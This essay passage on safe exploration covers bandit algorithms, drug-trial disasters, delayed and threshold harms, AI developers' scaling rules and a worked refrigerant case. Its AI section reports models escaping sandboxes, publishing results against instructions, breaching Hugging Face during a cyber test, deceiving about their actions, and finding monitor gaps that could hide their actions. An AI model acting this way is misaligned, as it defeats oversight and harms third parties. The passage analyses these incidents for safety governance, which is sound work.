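The rover also didn't run the version of the algorithm that the safety theorem covers. For a 1% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives margins for error that are hundreds of times wider after 100 measurements than the ones Turchetta and colleagues used. A rover with margins that wide would probably never have left its starting place. The researchers chose narrower margins meant to make each step safe individually, and tuned the model's settings until the rover was both safe and useful. They acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without any prior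 knowledge, for instance if safety can jump between neighbouring states.

### Starting from a cautious policy

A designer can give the agent a complete but cautious policy instead of a list of safe actions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this a *policy prior* in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It might be learned in a simulator or from records of earlier behaviour. Their algorithm, SOOPER, tries bolder actions but switches to the cautious policy when the danger gets too high.

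SOOPER decides when to hand over to the cautious policy by keeping a running total of harm, which the paper calls cost, and comparing it with a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. If a bold action followed by the cautious policy would add at most 5, the total would be at most 9 and the agent goes ahead. If it might add 7, the cautious policy takes over. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what will happen, and the more they disagree, the more harm it assumes. As it gathers data, the networks agree more often, so it hands over less often.

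The agent can practise dangerous manoeuvres inside its learned model of the world. Each practice run ends at the point where the cautious policy would have taken over in reality, and the agent receives only the reward that policy would be expected to earn from there. It therefore learns to prefer plans that don't trigger the cautious policy.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five tasks whose physics differed from the physics used to train the cautious policy. It stayed within its safety limit on all five and did at least as well as any rival that also did so. It also succeeded at balancing a pole using only camera images. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, it stayed within its safety limit and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy alone.

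The proof that SOOPER stays safe assumes that the cautious policy is safe in every world the agent considers plausible, and that the real world is one of them. It also requires known limits on how steeply the agent's surroundings, rewards and costs can vary. So a designer who replaces a safe set with a safe policy still needs most of the same prior knowledge.

The budget also limits *average* harm. If a catastrophe counts as 1,000 units of harm and the budget is 10, the agent may take up to a 1% chance of catastrophe. The agent learns in episodes, and someone puts the car back at the start after each one. Guarantees about particular dangerous states and learning without such resets both matter greatly for an agent near a trap, but Wendl and colleagues name both as problems still to solve.

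### Ten minutes apart

Drug developers were gradually widening the range of doses they treated as safe long before there were algorithms for this. They give the first volunteers a dose far below one that animals have tolerated, then raise it if nothing goes wrong.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men at a private trial unit in a London hospital took part in the first human test of TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight each week for at least four weeks. The volunteers' dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times smaller.

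*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which six men received the drug and two a placebo, with 10 minutes between one man's infusion and the next. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, and within 95 minutes all six men given the drug had back pain. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of *cytokines*, the molecules that immune cells use to signal to each other. Within 16 hours the six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, two of them after long periods on organ support.

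At that pace, at least six of the eight men had started their infusions before the first headache could appear. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already unwell when the last received the drug. If the investigators had waited two hours after treating the first man, they could have spared the other five.

The factor of 500 was less protective than it looks, partly because a drug's effect needn't shrink in proportion to its dose. Suppose a drug occupies half of its target molecules at a concentration of 1 unit. At a concentration of *c* units, the standard formula gives the occupied share as *c*/(*c* + 1). At 5,000 units, the drug occupies almost all of its targets. Cutting the concentration 500-fold, to 10 units, still leaves 91% of them occupied. Reducing that share to 10% would require cutting the concentration by a further factor of 90.

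The trial also moved from monkeys to humans, and lowering the dose could not make that step smaller. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the disaster to a difference between monkeys and humans in which T cells carry CD28, the molecule that TGN1412 binds to. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the other end of the antibody, which attaches to different cells. In SafeOpt's terms, the investigators measured distance by dose and overlooked the change of species, which affected safety most. A slight rise in the monkeys' cytokine levels had hinted at the danger.

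An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations that December, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that, for new drugs of this kind, the group wanted only one person to receive the first dose, with enough time for any reaction to develop before anyone else received the drug. This practice is now called *sentinel dosing*.

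Researchers also began choosing the starting dose by estimating the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, the *minimal anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), instead of dividing the highest dose that was harmless in animals by a safety factor. They base the estimate partly on tests with human cells. *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends this method for drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, because small increases in dose can produce sudden large effects that ordinary animal tests miss.

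The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that the agency revised it after a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, France, in 2016. The new version covers when to stop a study, how to review safety data as they come in, and when to move to the next dose, according to the agency's notice, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017). Someone running a trial therefore has to decide in advance what would count as a bad result.

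### Waiting long enough

Sentinel dosing would have worked for TGN1412 because the harm appeared within two hours. With slower harms, the agent takes more steps before it learns that an earlier one was a mistake. If it multiplies the scale of an activity by *g* at each step, waits time *w* between steps, and the harm takes time *D* to appear, the activity will have grown by a factor of about *g*^(*D*/*w*) by the time the agent sees the harm. An activity that doubles every year and whose harm takes ten years to appear will have grown about 1,000-fold before anyone notices, and the damage from CFCs took more than ten years to become apparent.

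If harm can be delayed, the agent can guard against it by waiting at least as long as the delay before each new step, but this can be very slow. Growing a million-fold takes about 20 doublings, or 200 years with a ten-year wait after each. Tenfold steps would take only 60 years, but the first harmful step could then be ten times larger than the last harmless one. The agent also has to know roughly how long the delay might be, and it can't learn this from a record of harmless steps, so choosing the waiting time requires a danger prior too.

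A trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, failed in this way in 1993. Animals had tolerated 100 times the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients lasting two or four weeks found no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, a patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but Attarwala reports the damage continued to appear in others. Five patients died, and two survived only because of liver transplants. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that a transporter the test animals lacked carried the drug into *mitochondria*, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, where it entered their DNA. Giving the first dose to one person and watching him for a day, or even a month, would not have revealed the danger.

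### Harm that arrives all at once

Widening permissions step by step also gives no protection if the harm begins at a threshold, as with a reaction that is harmless in a flask but explodes in a tank. Measuring such a reaction gives some warning, but not enough.

In a simple textbook model developed by the chemist Nikolai Semenov, a vessel settles at the temperature where the heat it produces equals the heat it loses through its walls. The reaction speeds up as it warms, so above a certain critical width the two never balance and the vessel explodes. Suppose that at the critical width the vessel is 10 °C warmer than the room. The model then gives these temperatures for narrower vessels of the same shape:

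| Width, as a share of the critical width | Temperature above the room |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 °C |
| 80% | 4.7 °C |
| 90% | 6.1 °C |
| 100% | 10 °C |
| Above 100% | Rises until the vessel explodes |

An agent that has reached 90% of the critical width has seen the temperature rise by 1.4 °C over the last step. Suppose it cautiously assumes the temperature could rise twice as fast from now on, and treats anything up to 20 °C above the room as safe. Under SafeOpt's rule, it could then go straight to almost 140% of the critical width, and the vessel would explode.

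Someone who knew Semenov's theory would stop well short of that, because the theory predicts where the balance fails, which the measurements can't do. Without the theory, an agent could take smaller steps and check whether the slope is rising. That would help here, but not where the slope stays constant right up to the limit, as the pump's did.

### Harm that stays small

Taking small steps also makes sense only if a small mistake does limited damage. TGN1412 harmed six people because six people received it. But bacteria reproduce, so releasing only a few may not limit the damage. If 100 cells escape and double every day, there will be more than 100 billion after 30 days. With organisms that can spread this way, possibly including mirror bacteria, the first step may be as dangerous as the last.

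If an agent keeps its steps small enough to limit damage, they may be too small to reveal rare harms, such as the nerve disease that followed the swine flu vaccine. If six volunteers take a drug and none falls ill, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only harms that affect more than about 39% of people.

### When control is easiest

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a similar conflict for whole societies. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, people can still change a technology early in its life, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. The effects become clear once the technology is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change because factories, jobs and habits depend on it.

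Widening permissions step by step eases the dilemma only if people learn about the dangers faster than they come to depend on what has been permitted. A company that sells a new material to ten customers can withdraw it easily but may learn little about rare or slow harms. After selling to a million customers, it may know much more, but it now has competitors, contracts and a factory to pay for. The people who profit from a harmless step also see it as a reason to take the next one, regardless of how much evidence it provides about the danger.

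Collingridge's dilemma doesn't apply to every technology. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that it rests on assumptions about timing, what people can know and who has the power to act, and questions whether these still hold. With mirror life, for example, existing theory let biologists describe the danger before the technology existed.

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) recommends making decisions that people can reverse or correct later, rather than trying to forecast better, and describes how competition, long lead times and large scale make that harder. An agent could follow this advice by keeping the older method in working order and checking, before each step, how long it would take to withdraw. It would still have to distinguish reversing a decision from reversing its effects. The investigators in the fialuridine trial stopped giving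 the drug as soon as they saw the harm it was doing, but it was already in their patients' cells.

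## How AI developers limit what their systems may do next

AI developers expand what their systems can do whenever they train a more capable model, connect it to tools, let employees use it or release it to the public. Anthropic published the first written rules for these steps in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Expanding step by step requires small changes, enough time to see their effects, and a way to undo them.

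OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is *High* if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and *Critical* if it opens a new route "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

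Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, untrustworthy AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

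| Step | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Tighter security at High, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | A promised delay only for models that could automate AI research, and only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Use by employees | For High cyber capability, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
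| Public release | Safeguards against misuse first, for models with High biological or cyber capability | Protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, and a published analysis of any significantly more capable model |

### Dangers that nobody has listed

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm and that someone can measure it. A chemical regulator with the same criteria in 1930 would not have tracked damage to the ozone layer. Even a Critical threshold covers only new dangers that OpenAI has already described. The company separately studies some less understood abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its safeguards, but has not set thresholds for them.

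An internal model soon exposed gaps in such rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the task's public instructions said to publish the result, but OpenAI had told the model to share it only inside the company. After about an hour, the model got out of the sandbox and published the result.

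OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour. Results from earlier models were also poor evidence about the new one, much as the pump's first two speeds were poor evidence about the third.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor and then restored limited access. This is close to how developers should expand access in steps, but it worked because the first failures were visible and did little damage.

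### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of task before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

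Test results gave a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks.

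In this case, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them as of April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. In the meantime, it held back many Astra tasks and let others continue under stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. The rule did slow OpenAI down, but the company worked out which safeguards would satisfy it while the rule was already holding up its work.

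Some test results supported releasing Astra. OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In another test, which tried to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on other filters, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

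Astra's good results didn't carry over to its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer would have been wrong to treat the new version as a small step from a safe one. OpenAI cancelled its release later that month. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission.

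OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments and fixed the flaws they found.

### Arguing that a training run is safe

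In September OpenAI also set out how a developer could make a *safety case* for training a new model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. thezvi wasn't sure OpenAI's version would be enough, but thought fully carrying it out would be a great improvement.

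OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release.

Under a capability threshold, a developer can proceed with a model that shows no sign of a listed danger. If a safety case is required, the developer must hold the model back until someone can argue that it is safe. This is a better default for unprecedented situations, where there is usually no evidence either way.

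A safety case can still leave out a danger, as the physicists' arguments about colliders did. If OpenAI had written one for its long-running model, it would probably have relied on the same tests that missed the problem. Anthropic warned in its 2024 policy revision that predefined tests may miss emerging risks, and it now recommends that developers provide a strong argument instead of a fixed list of controls.

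Limits on access depend less on a complete list of possible harms. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, which blocks every harm that would need one, including harms nobody has thought of. The researchers who designed new viruses gained similar protection by choosing a family that cannot infect people. But cutting the connection doesn't stop a person from later carrying out a model's dangerous idea, and the protection ends when the model needs the internet to be useful.

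### Whether harm shows up in time

OpenAI has become much quicker at noticing when a model breaks out. It replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September incident is better evidence, because OpenAI built the new system after July, partly in response to that incident. Monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

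For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is pessimistic because it treats an unexplained alert as real. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The monitoring has had gaps. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

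Even perfect monitoring of this kind would catch only models that misbehave. It would not flag a model that followed its instructions and helped a company develop a sedative like thalidomide. Harms that take months to appear are also hard to catch when developers release models so quickly. OpenAI gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether a step can be undone

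A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but it can't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI's long-running model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and published it as an entry in a public competition. The company quickly closed the entry, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those came from an Anthropic model, which credited OpenAI's model. This result was harmless, but a dangerous discovery could spread the same way.

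Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is harder to reverse than offering access, because nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's framework lists publishing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. Developers can keep a release reversible for longer by giving a few testers access first, as with Astra's cyber abilities.

### Who decides

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. The board can reverse a decision.

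At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if Anthropic both has a model that could automate AI research and removes important information from its public risk report.

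The people who approve a step usually run the company that stands to profit from it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that leading developers "largely set their own rules", and he calls for mandatory national safety requirements and independent assessments. Existing law covers part of the problem. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but inside the company it covers only some risks from models that get around oversight. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

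### Should developers slow down?

Lehane argues that the pace of AI progress should increasingly depend on confidence in safety, and that governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. The main objection is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

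Whether a pause by one careful company reduces the overall risk depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each release one model a year, and the models carry a 1% and a 3% chance of catastrophe respectively. The combined risk is about 4% a year. If the careful company pauses and its rival carries on as before, the risk falls to 3%. If the rival takes over the careful company's customers and staff and releases two models a year, the risk rises to about 6%. Anthropic says the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy but was likely enough to prepare for.

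It promises a delay only while it has a significant lead, or while all its competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. SafeOpt keeps its safety threshold fixed while the agent learns, but under the developers' rules the standard can drop because a competitor took a bigger risk, even if nobody has learned anything reassuring about the danger.

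thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change from Anthropic's earlier policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow. It adds that the result depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

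Another argument for speed is defence. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the need to defend against other AI systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In the same passage, quoted by Willison (2026), he says that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Some evidence suggests the benefit is real. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers could exploit, and Brotli's maintainers then released a fix. But OpenAI found the flaw while training of its most capable models was paused, so a developer can do some of this defensive work without a smarter model.

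Delay also postpones benefits such as new medicines. Lehane replies that people won't adopt a technology they don't trust, so safeguards help people get those benefits. That is plausible for products people choose to use, but it doesn't show that any particular delay does more good than harm.

thezvi suggested a pause designed to avoid the competition problem. At the end of September he thought Anthropic had a clear lead, so he proposed that it hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic's own promise to delay while it is ahead would not have required this, because it applies only to models that could automate AI research.

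## A worked case in which an agent proposes a new refrigerant

Suppose an AI agent has passed all its developer's checks and designs a refrigerant for a chemical company. The gas beats existing refrigerants on every test the company runs, and the agent proposes making 100,000 tonnes of it a year. The agent has followed its instructions, so only the gas itself is left to judge.

The agent and its refrigerant are invented, and every figure about them is assumed. Figures about existing refrigerants are measured, or calculated from measurements, unless the text says otherwise. Existing refrigerants are the best guide available because the industry has had to decide whether to adopt a new one several times since it began phasing out CFCs.

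### What replaced CFCs

The table shows one widely used refrigerant from each generation. The warming figure is the effect of 1 kg of the gas over 100 years, compared with 1 kg of carbon dioxide.

| Refrigerant | Lifetime in the atmosphere | Warming (CO₂ = 1) | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 100 years | 10,900 | Destroys ozone |
| HCFC-22 | 12 years | 1,810 | Destroys some ozone |
| HFC-134a | 14 years | 1,430 | Warms the climate |
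| HFO-1234yf | About 12 days | Below 1 | Forms a persistent acid |

*Hydrochlorofluorocarbons* (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which lets most of the gas break down before it reaches the ozone layer. Kilogram for kilogram, HCFC-22 does about 5% as much damage to ozone as the worst CFCs. *Hydrofluorocarbons* (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they do almost no damage to ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. *Hydrofluoroolefins* (HFOs) have a double bond between two carbon atoms, so they react within days, too soon to cause much warming. Carmakers switched from CFC-12 to HFC-134a in the 1990s. HFO-1234yf has been in almost all new cars since 2017, according to Technology Networks' *“Climate-Friendly” Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe*.

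Most of these drawbacks were expected. Governments accepted HCFCs in 1990 as a stopgap, and the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs as greenhouse gases in 1997. Chemists also knew in the 1990s that HFC-134a forms some of the acid that now worries regulators. Each time, the industry screened mainly for the harm it was trying to avoid and accepted a smaller one.

That was often a good trade. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to cut HFCs, should avoid 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to an estimate in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world HFC production peaked in 2023.

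But replacing a refrigerant is slow. In July 2026, countries were still finishing the phase-out of HCFCs while cutting HFCs (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). Researchers expect the ozone hole to recover only by the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), almost a century after Farman's team reported it.

HFOs have also had a small unexpected effect. Garavagno and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of them react with ozone to form HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. EFCTC's *Recent paper on reaction of HFOs and HCFOs with ozone* calls the resulting warming extremely small. EFCTC represents companies that make HFOs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reported yields of HFC-23 are low.

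### The dispute over trifluoroacetic acid

The larger worry about HFO-1234yf is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which forms as the gas breaks down and then washes out in rain. Some pesticides also form TFA. Natural processes break it down too slowly to help, and it moves easily through soil into groundwater. It is also difficult to remove from drinking water, as *The chemicals that keep us cool leave something behind* (Atwater, 2026) reports from North Carolina.

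University of Bristol researchers used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate the contribution from cars, according to Technology Networks. The world emits about 22 times as much HFC-134a as HFO-1234yf, but the newer gas may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA, or roughly 16 times as much per kilogram. In parts of Europe, the newer gas may deposit up to 3.6 times as much TFA as the older one. The three-quarters estimate assumes that HFC-134a forms little TFA, which is uncertain.

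In May 2025 the European Chemicals Agency published a German request to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. The German authorities said they based the request on TFA's intrinsic danger, not on the actual risk to health, according to Agence Europe's *German authorities want to classify trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) as toxic to reproduction*. The agency's risk committee agreed unanimously in June 2026, citing harm to fetal development, as ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026) reports. The European Commission still has to act on the recommendation, which one chemist expects to take 9 to 15 months, according to Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant*.

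In July 2026 EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, cut the daily intake of TFA it considers safe from 0.05 to 0.014 mg per kilogram of body weight. It had new evidence that TFA changes the level of a thyroid hormone, and it added a safety margin because nobody has adequately studied cancer, long-term toxicity or effects on the developing immune system. PAN Europe's *EFSA’s new health-based values for TFA urge the ban of PFAS pesticides* quotes a toxicologist who thinks the new limit is still too high.

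Other bodies are less worried. EFCTC notes that a United Nations panel in 2024 called the risk to people from TFA in surface water "de minimis", or too small to matter, at current concentrations. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, says in *Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in food* (2026) that researchers have seen the reproductive harm only in animals given doses of TFA far above environmental levels. Agencies also disagree on whether TFA is one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". The EU counts it as one, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's definition in a 2023 reporting rule excludes it.

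Much of this disagreement is about which question to answer. TFA can be toxic at high doses and still do little harm today. Under the new EFSA limit, a person weighing 70 kg can safely consume about 1 mg a day. If her water contains 2 micrograms per litre and she drinks two litres a day (both assumed), she gets 0.4% of that limit from water. But if the concentration doubles every ten years (also assumed), she will reach the limit from water alone in about 80 years. By then nobody could remove the TFA from the groundwater. The UN's Environmental Effects Assessment Panel now has instructions to assess how such breakdown products accumulate.

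### What is unprecedented about the new gas

The company has learned from all this. Its tests show that the agent's gas is not flammable, has low toxicity in animals, contains no chlorine or bromine, lasts 20 days in the atmosphere, causes less warming than carbon dioxide and forms no TFA. Cooling systems that use it need 10% less electricity.

A novelty detector that compared the gas with existing refrigerants on these properties would find it similar to the HFOs and raise no alarm. But the gas breaks down into a different acid, which has never existed outside a laboratory, and the company has found no microbe that can digest it. The proposal is unprecedented because this acid would accumulate in water and soil. The company noticed this only because people had learned from the TFA dispute to ask about breakdown products.

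### What theory can limit

The gas's chemistry limits some of the danger. It contains no chlorine or bromine, so it can't destroy ozone through the reactions that made CFCs dangerous. If half of a year's output eventually escapes, the escaped gas will directly cause less warming than 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same quantity of HFC-134a would cause as much warming as about 72 million tonnes.

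Theory can also be used to estimate roughly how much acid will be in the rain. Suppose each tonne of escaped gas forms a tonne of acid, for a total of 50,000 tonnes a year. About 500,000 cubic kilometres of rain and snow fall on the Earth each year (measured), so the average concentration would be 0.1 micrograms per litre. If the concentration is ten times the average near the places that use most of the gas, it would be 1 microgram per litre there.

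This limits the acid's concentration in rain, but not in plants that take it up or in places where water evaporates and leaves it behind. No theory predicts how a lifetime of exposure to the acid affects children or wheat.

### How far to trust the safety argument

The agent cites animal tests and the acid's low concentration to argue that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. A disaster here means serious harm to health or crops over large areas from an acid nobody can remove. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, the company must also allow for the chance that this argument is flawed.

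The record gives only a rough idea of how likely a flaw is. Of the four generations in the table, only CFCs had a main harm that came as a complete surprise. That suggests about 25%, but four cases are very few and today's tests are better, so we assume 10%. Most flaws would not matter much, so we assume a 1% chance of disaster if there is a flaw. The total risk is then about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the agent's figure of one in a million hardly changes it.

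Neither of those percentages is measured. A sensible chemist could defend a total ten times higher or ten times lower.

### What a pessimistic agent would do

For a pessimistic agent like Cohen and Hutter's, the answer depends on β, the share of probability that its list of world-models must cover. Suppose it has only two models, one in which the acid is harmless (99.9% probability) and one in which it causes a disaster (0.1%). If β is 99%, the agent ignores the disaster model and recommends full production. If β is 99.95%, it rejects both full production and a small outdoor trial, because even a trial would do some damage under the disaster model.

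It would keep to the fallback of refrigerants people already know how to handle. Umweltbundesamt's *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance* lists hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air as alternatives already on the market. Ammonia is poisonous and hydrocarbons burn, but engineers have long experience with both.

This fallback also reduces the benefit of the new gas. The company's proposal lists avoiding the warming from HFC-134a as a benefit, but carbon dioxide and ammonia avoid nearly all of it too. Compared with them, the gas only saves electricity, assumed here to be worth $1 billion a year.

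### What to ask an overseer

The choice of β is hard to defend either way, so the agent takes the proposal to an overseer at an environmental regulator. She can't say whether the acid is harmless, but she may know more than the agent about several things that affect the decision:

- whether repair workers really recover old gas or let it escape, which determines whether half is a realistic estimate
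- whether waterworks could filter out the acid, and who would pay
- how much permanent contamination people would accept for cheaper cooling
- which long-term studies are missing

The last answer is especially useful because the company can test the acid on animals and plants in a laboratory, at concentrations well above those expected in rain, without releasing any gas. The overseer can refuse to consider a release until the company has done these tests. If gaps remain, she can set a stricter limit, as EFSA did for TFA.

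### How much to release first

Laboratory studies can't reproduce decades of exposure in real soils and rivers. Suppose they find nothing alarming, and the company considers a trial of 1,000 tonnes a year, or 1% of the planned output. The company would use the refrigerant in large, tracked cooling systems, so that it could recover most of the gas, and wait as long as the harm might take to appear.

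The company would also have to pay for its own sampling of air, water and crops to look for the acid, because it shouldn't assume that existing monitoring would find a problem. At a meeting in November 2026, countries discussed more stations to monitor refrigerants in the atmosphere but couldn't agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed an unexplained gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the emissions that scientists infer from measurements of the air.

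The company now has to choose between full production, a trial and the fallback. These are the remaining inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gas causes a disaster | 0.1% | Assumed, from the two percentages above |
| Damage in a disaster, for each year of full production before anyone notices | $2 trillion | Assumed |
| Period for which the gas would be useful | 40 years | Assumed |
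| Chance that a trial reveals the danger, if there is one | 80% | Assumed, and probably generous |

Let *b* be the yearly benefit over the fallback in billions of dollars, and *D* the number of years before harm appears. The fallback is worth 0. Full production is worth 40*b* − 2*D*, because a 0.1% chance of $2 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion for each year before harm appears.

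A trial lasting *D* years gives up the benefit for that time but removes most of the risk, so it is worth (40 − *D*)*b* − 0.42*D*. The 0.42 consists of 0.40 for dangers the trial misses and 0.02 for damage the trial causes. These formulas leave out the small benefit during the trial and weight all years equally.

With a benefit of $1 billion a year and a delay of ten years, full production is worth $20 billion and starting with a trial is worth $25.8 billion, so the company should run the trial.

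### Where the decision changes

The best choice depends on both inputs:

| Benefit over the fallback | Harm appears after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion a year | Trial | Fallback | Fallback |
| $1 billion a year | Trial | Trial | Trial |
| $3 billion a year | Full production | Full production | Full production |

If the benefit is only $0.1 billion a year, the trial stops being worthwhile once the delay exceeds about eight years. A longer trial leaves fewer years to use the gas, and any danger it misses does more damage before someone notices.

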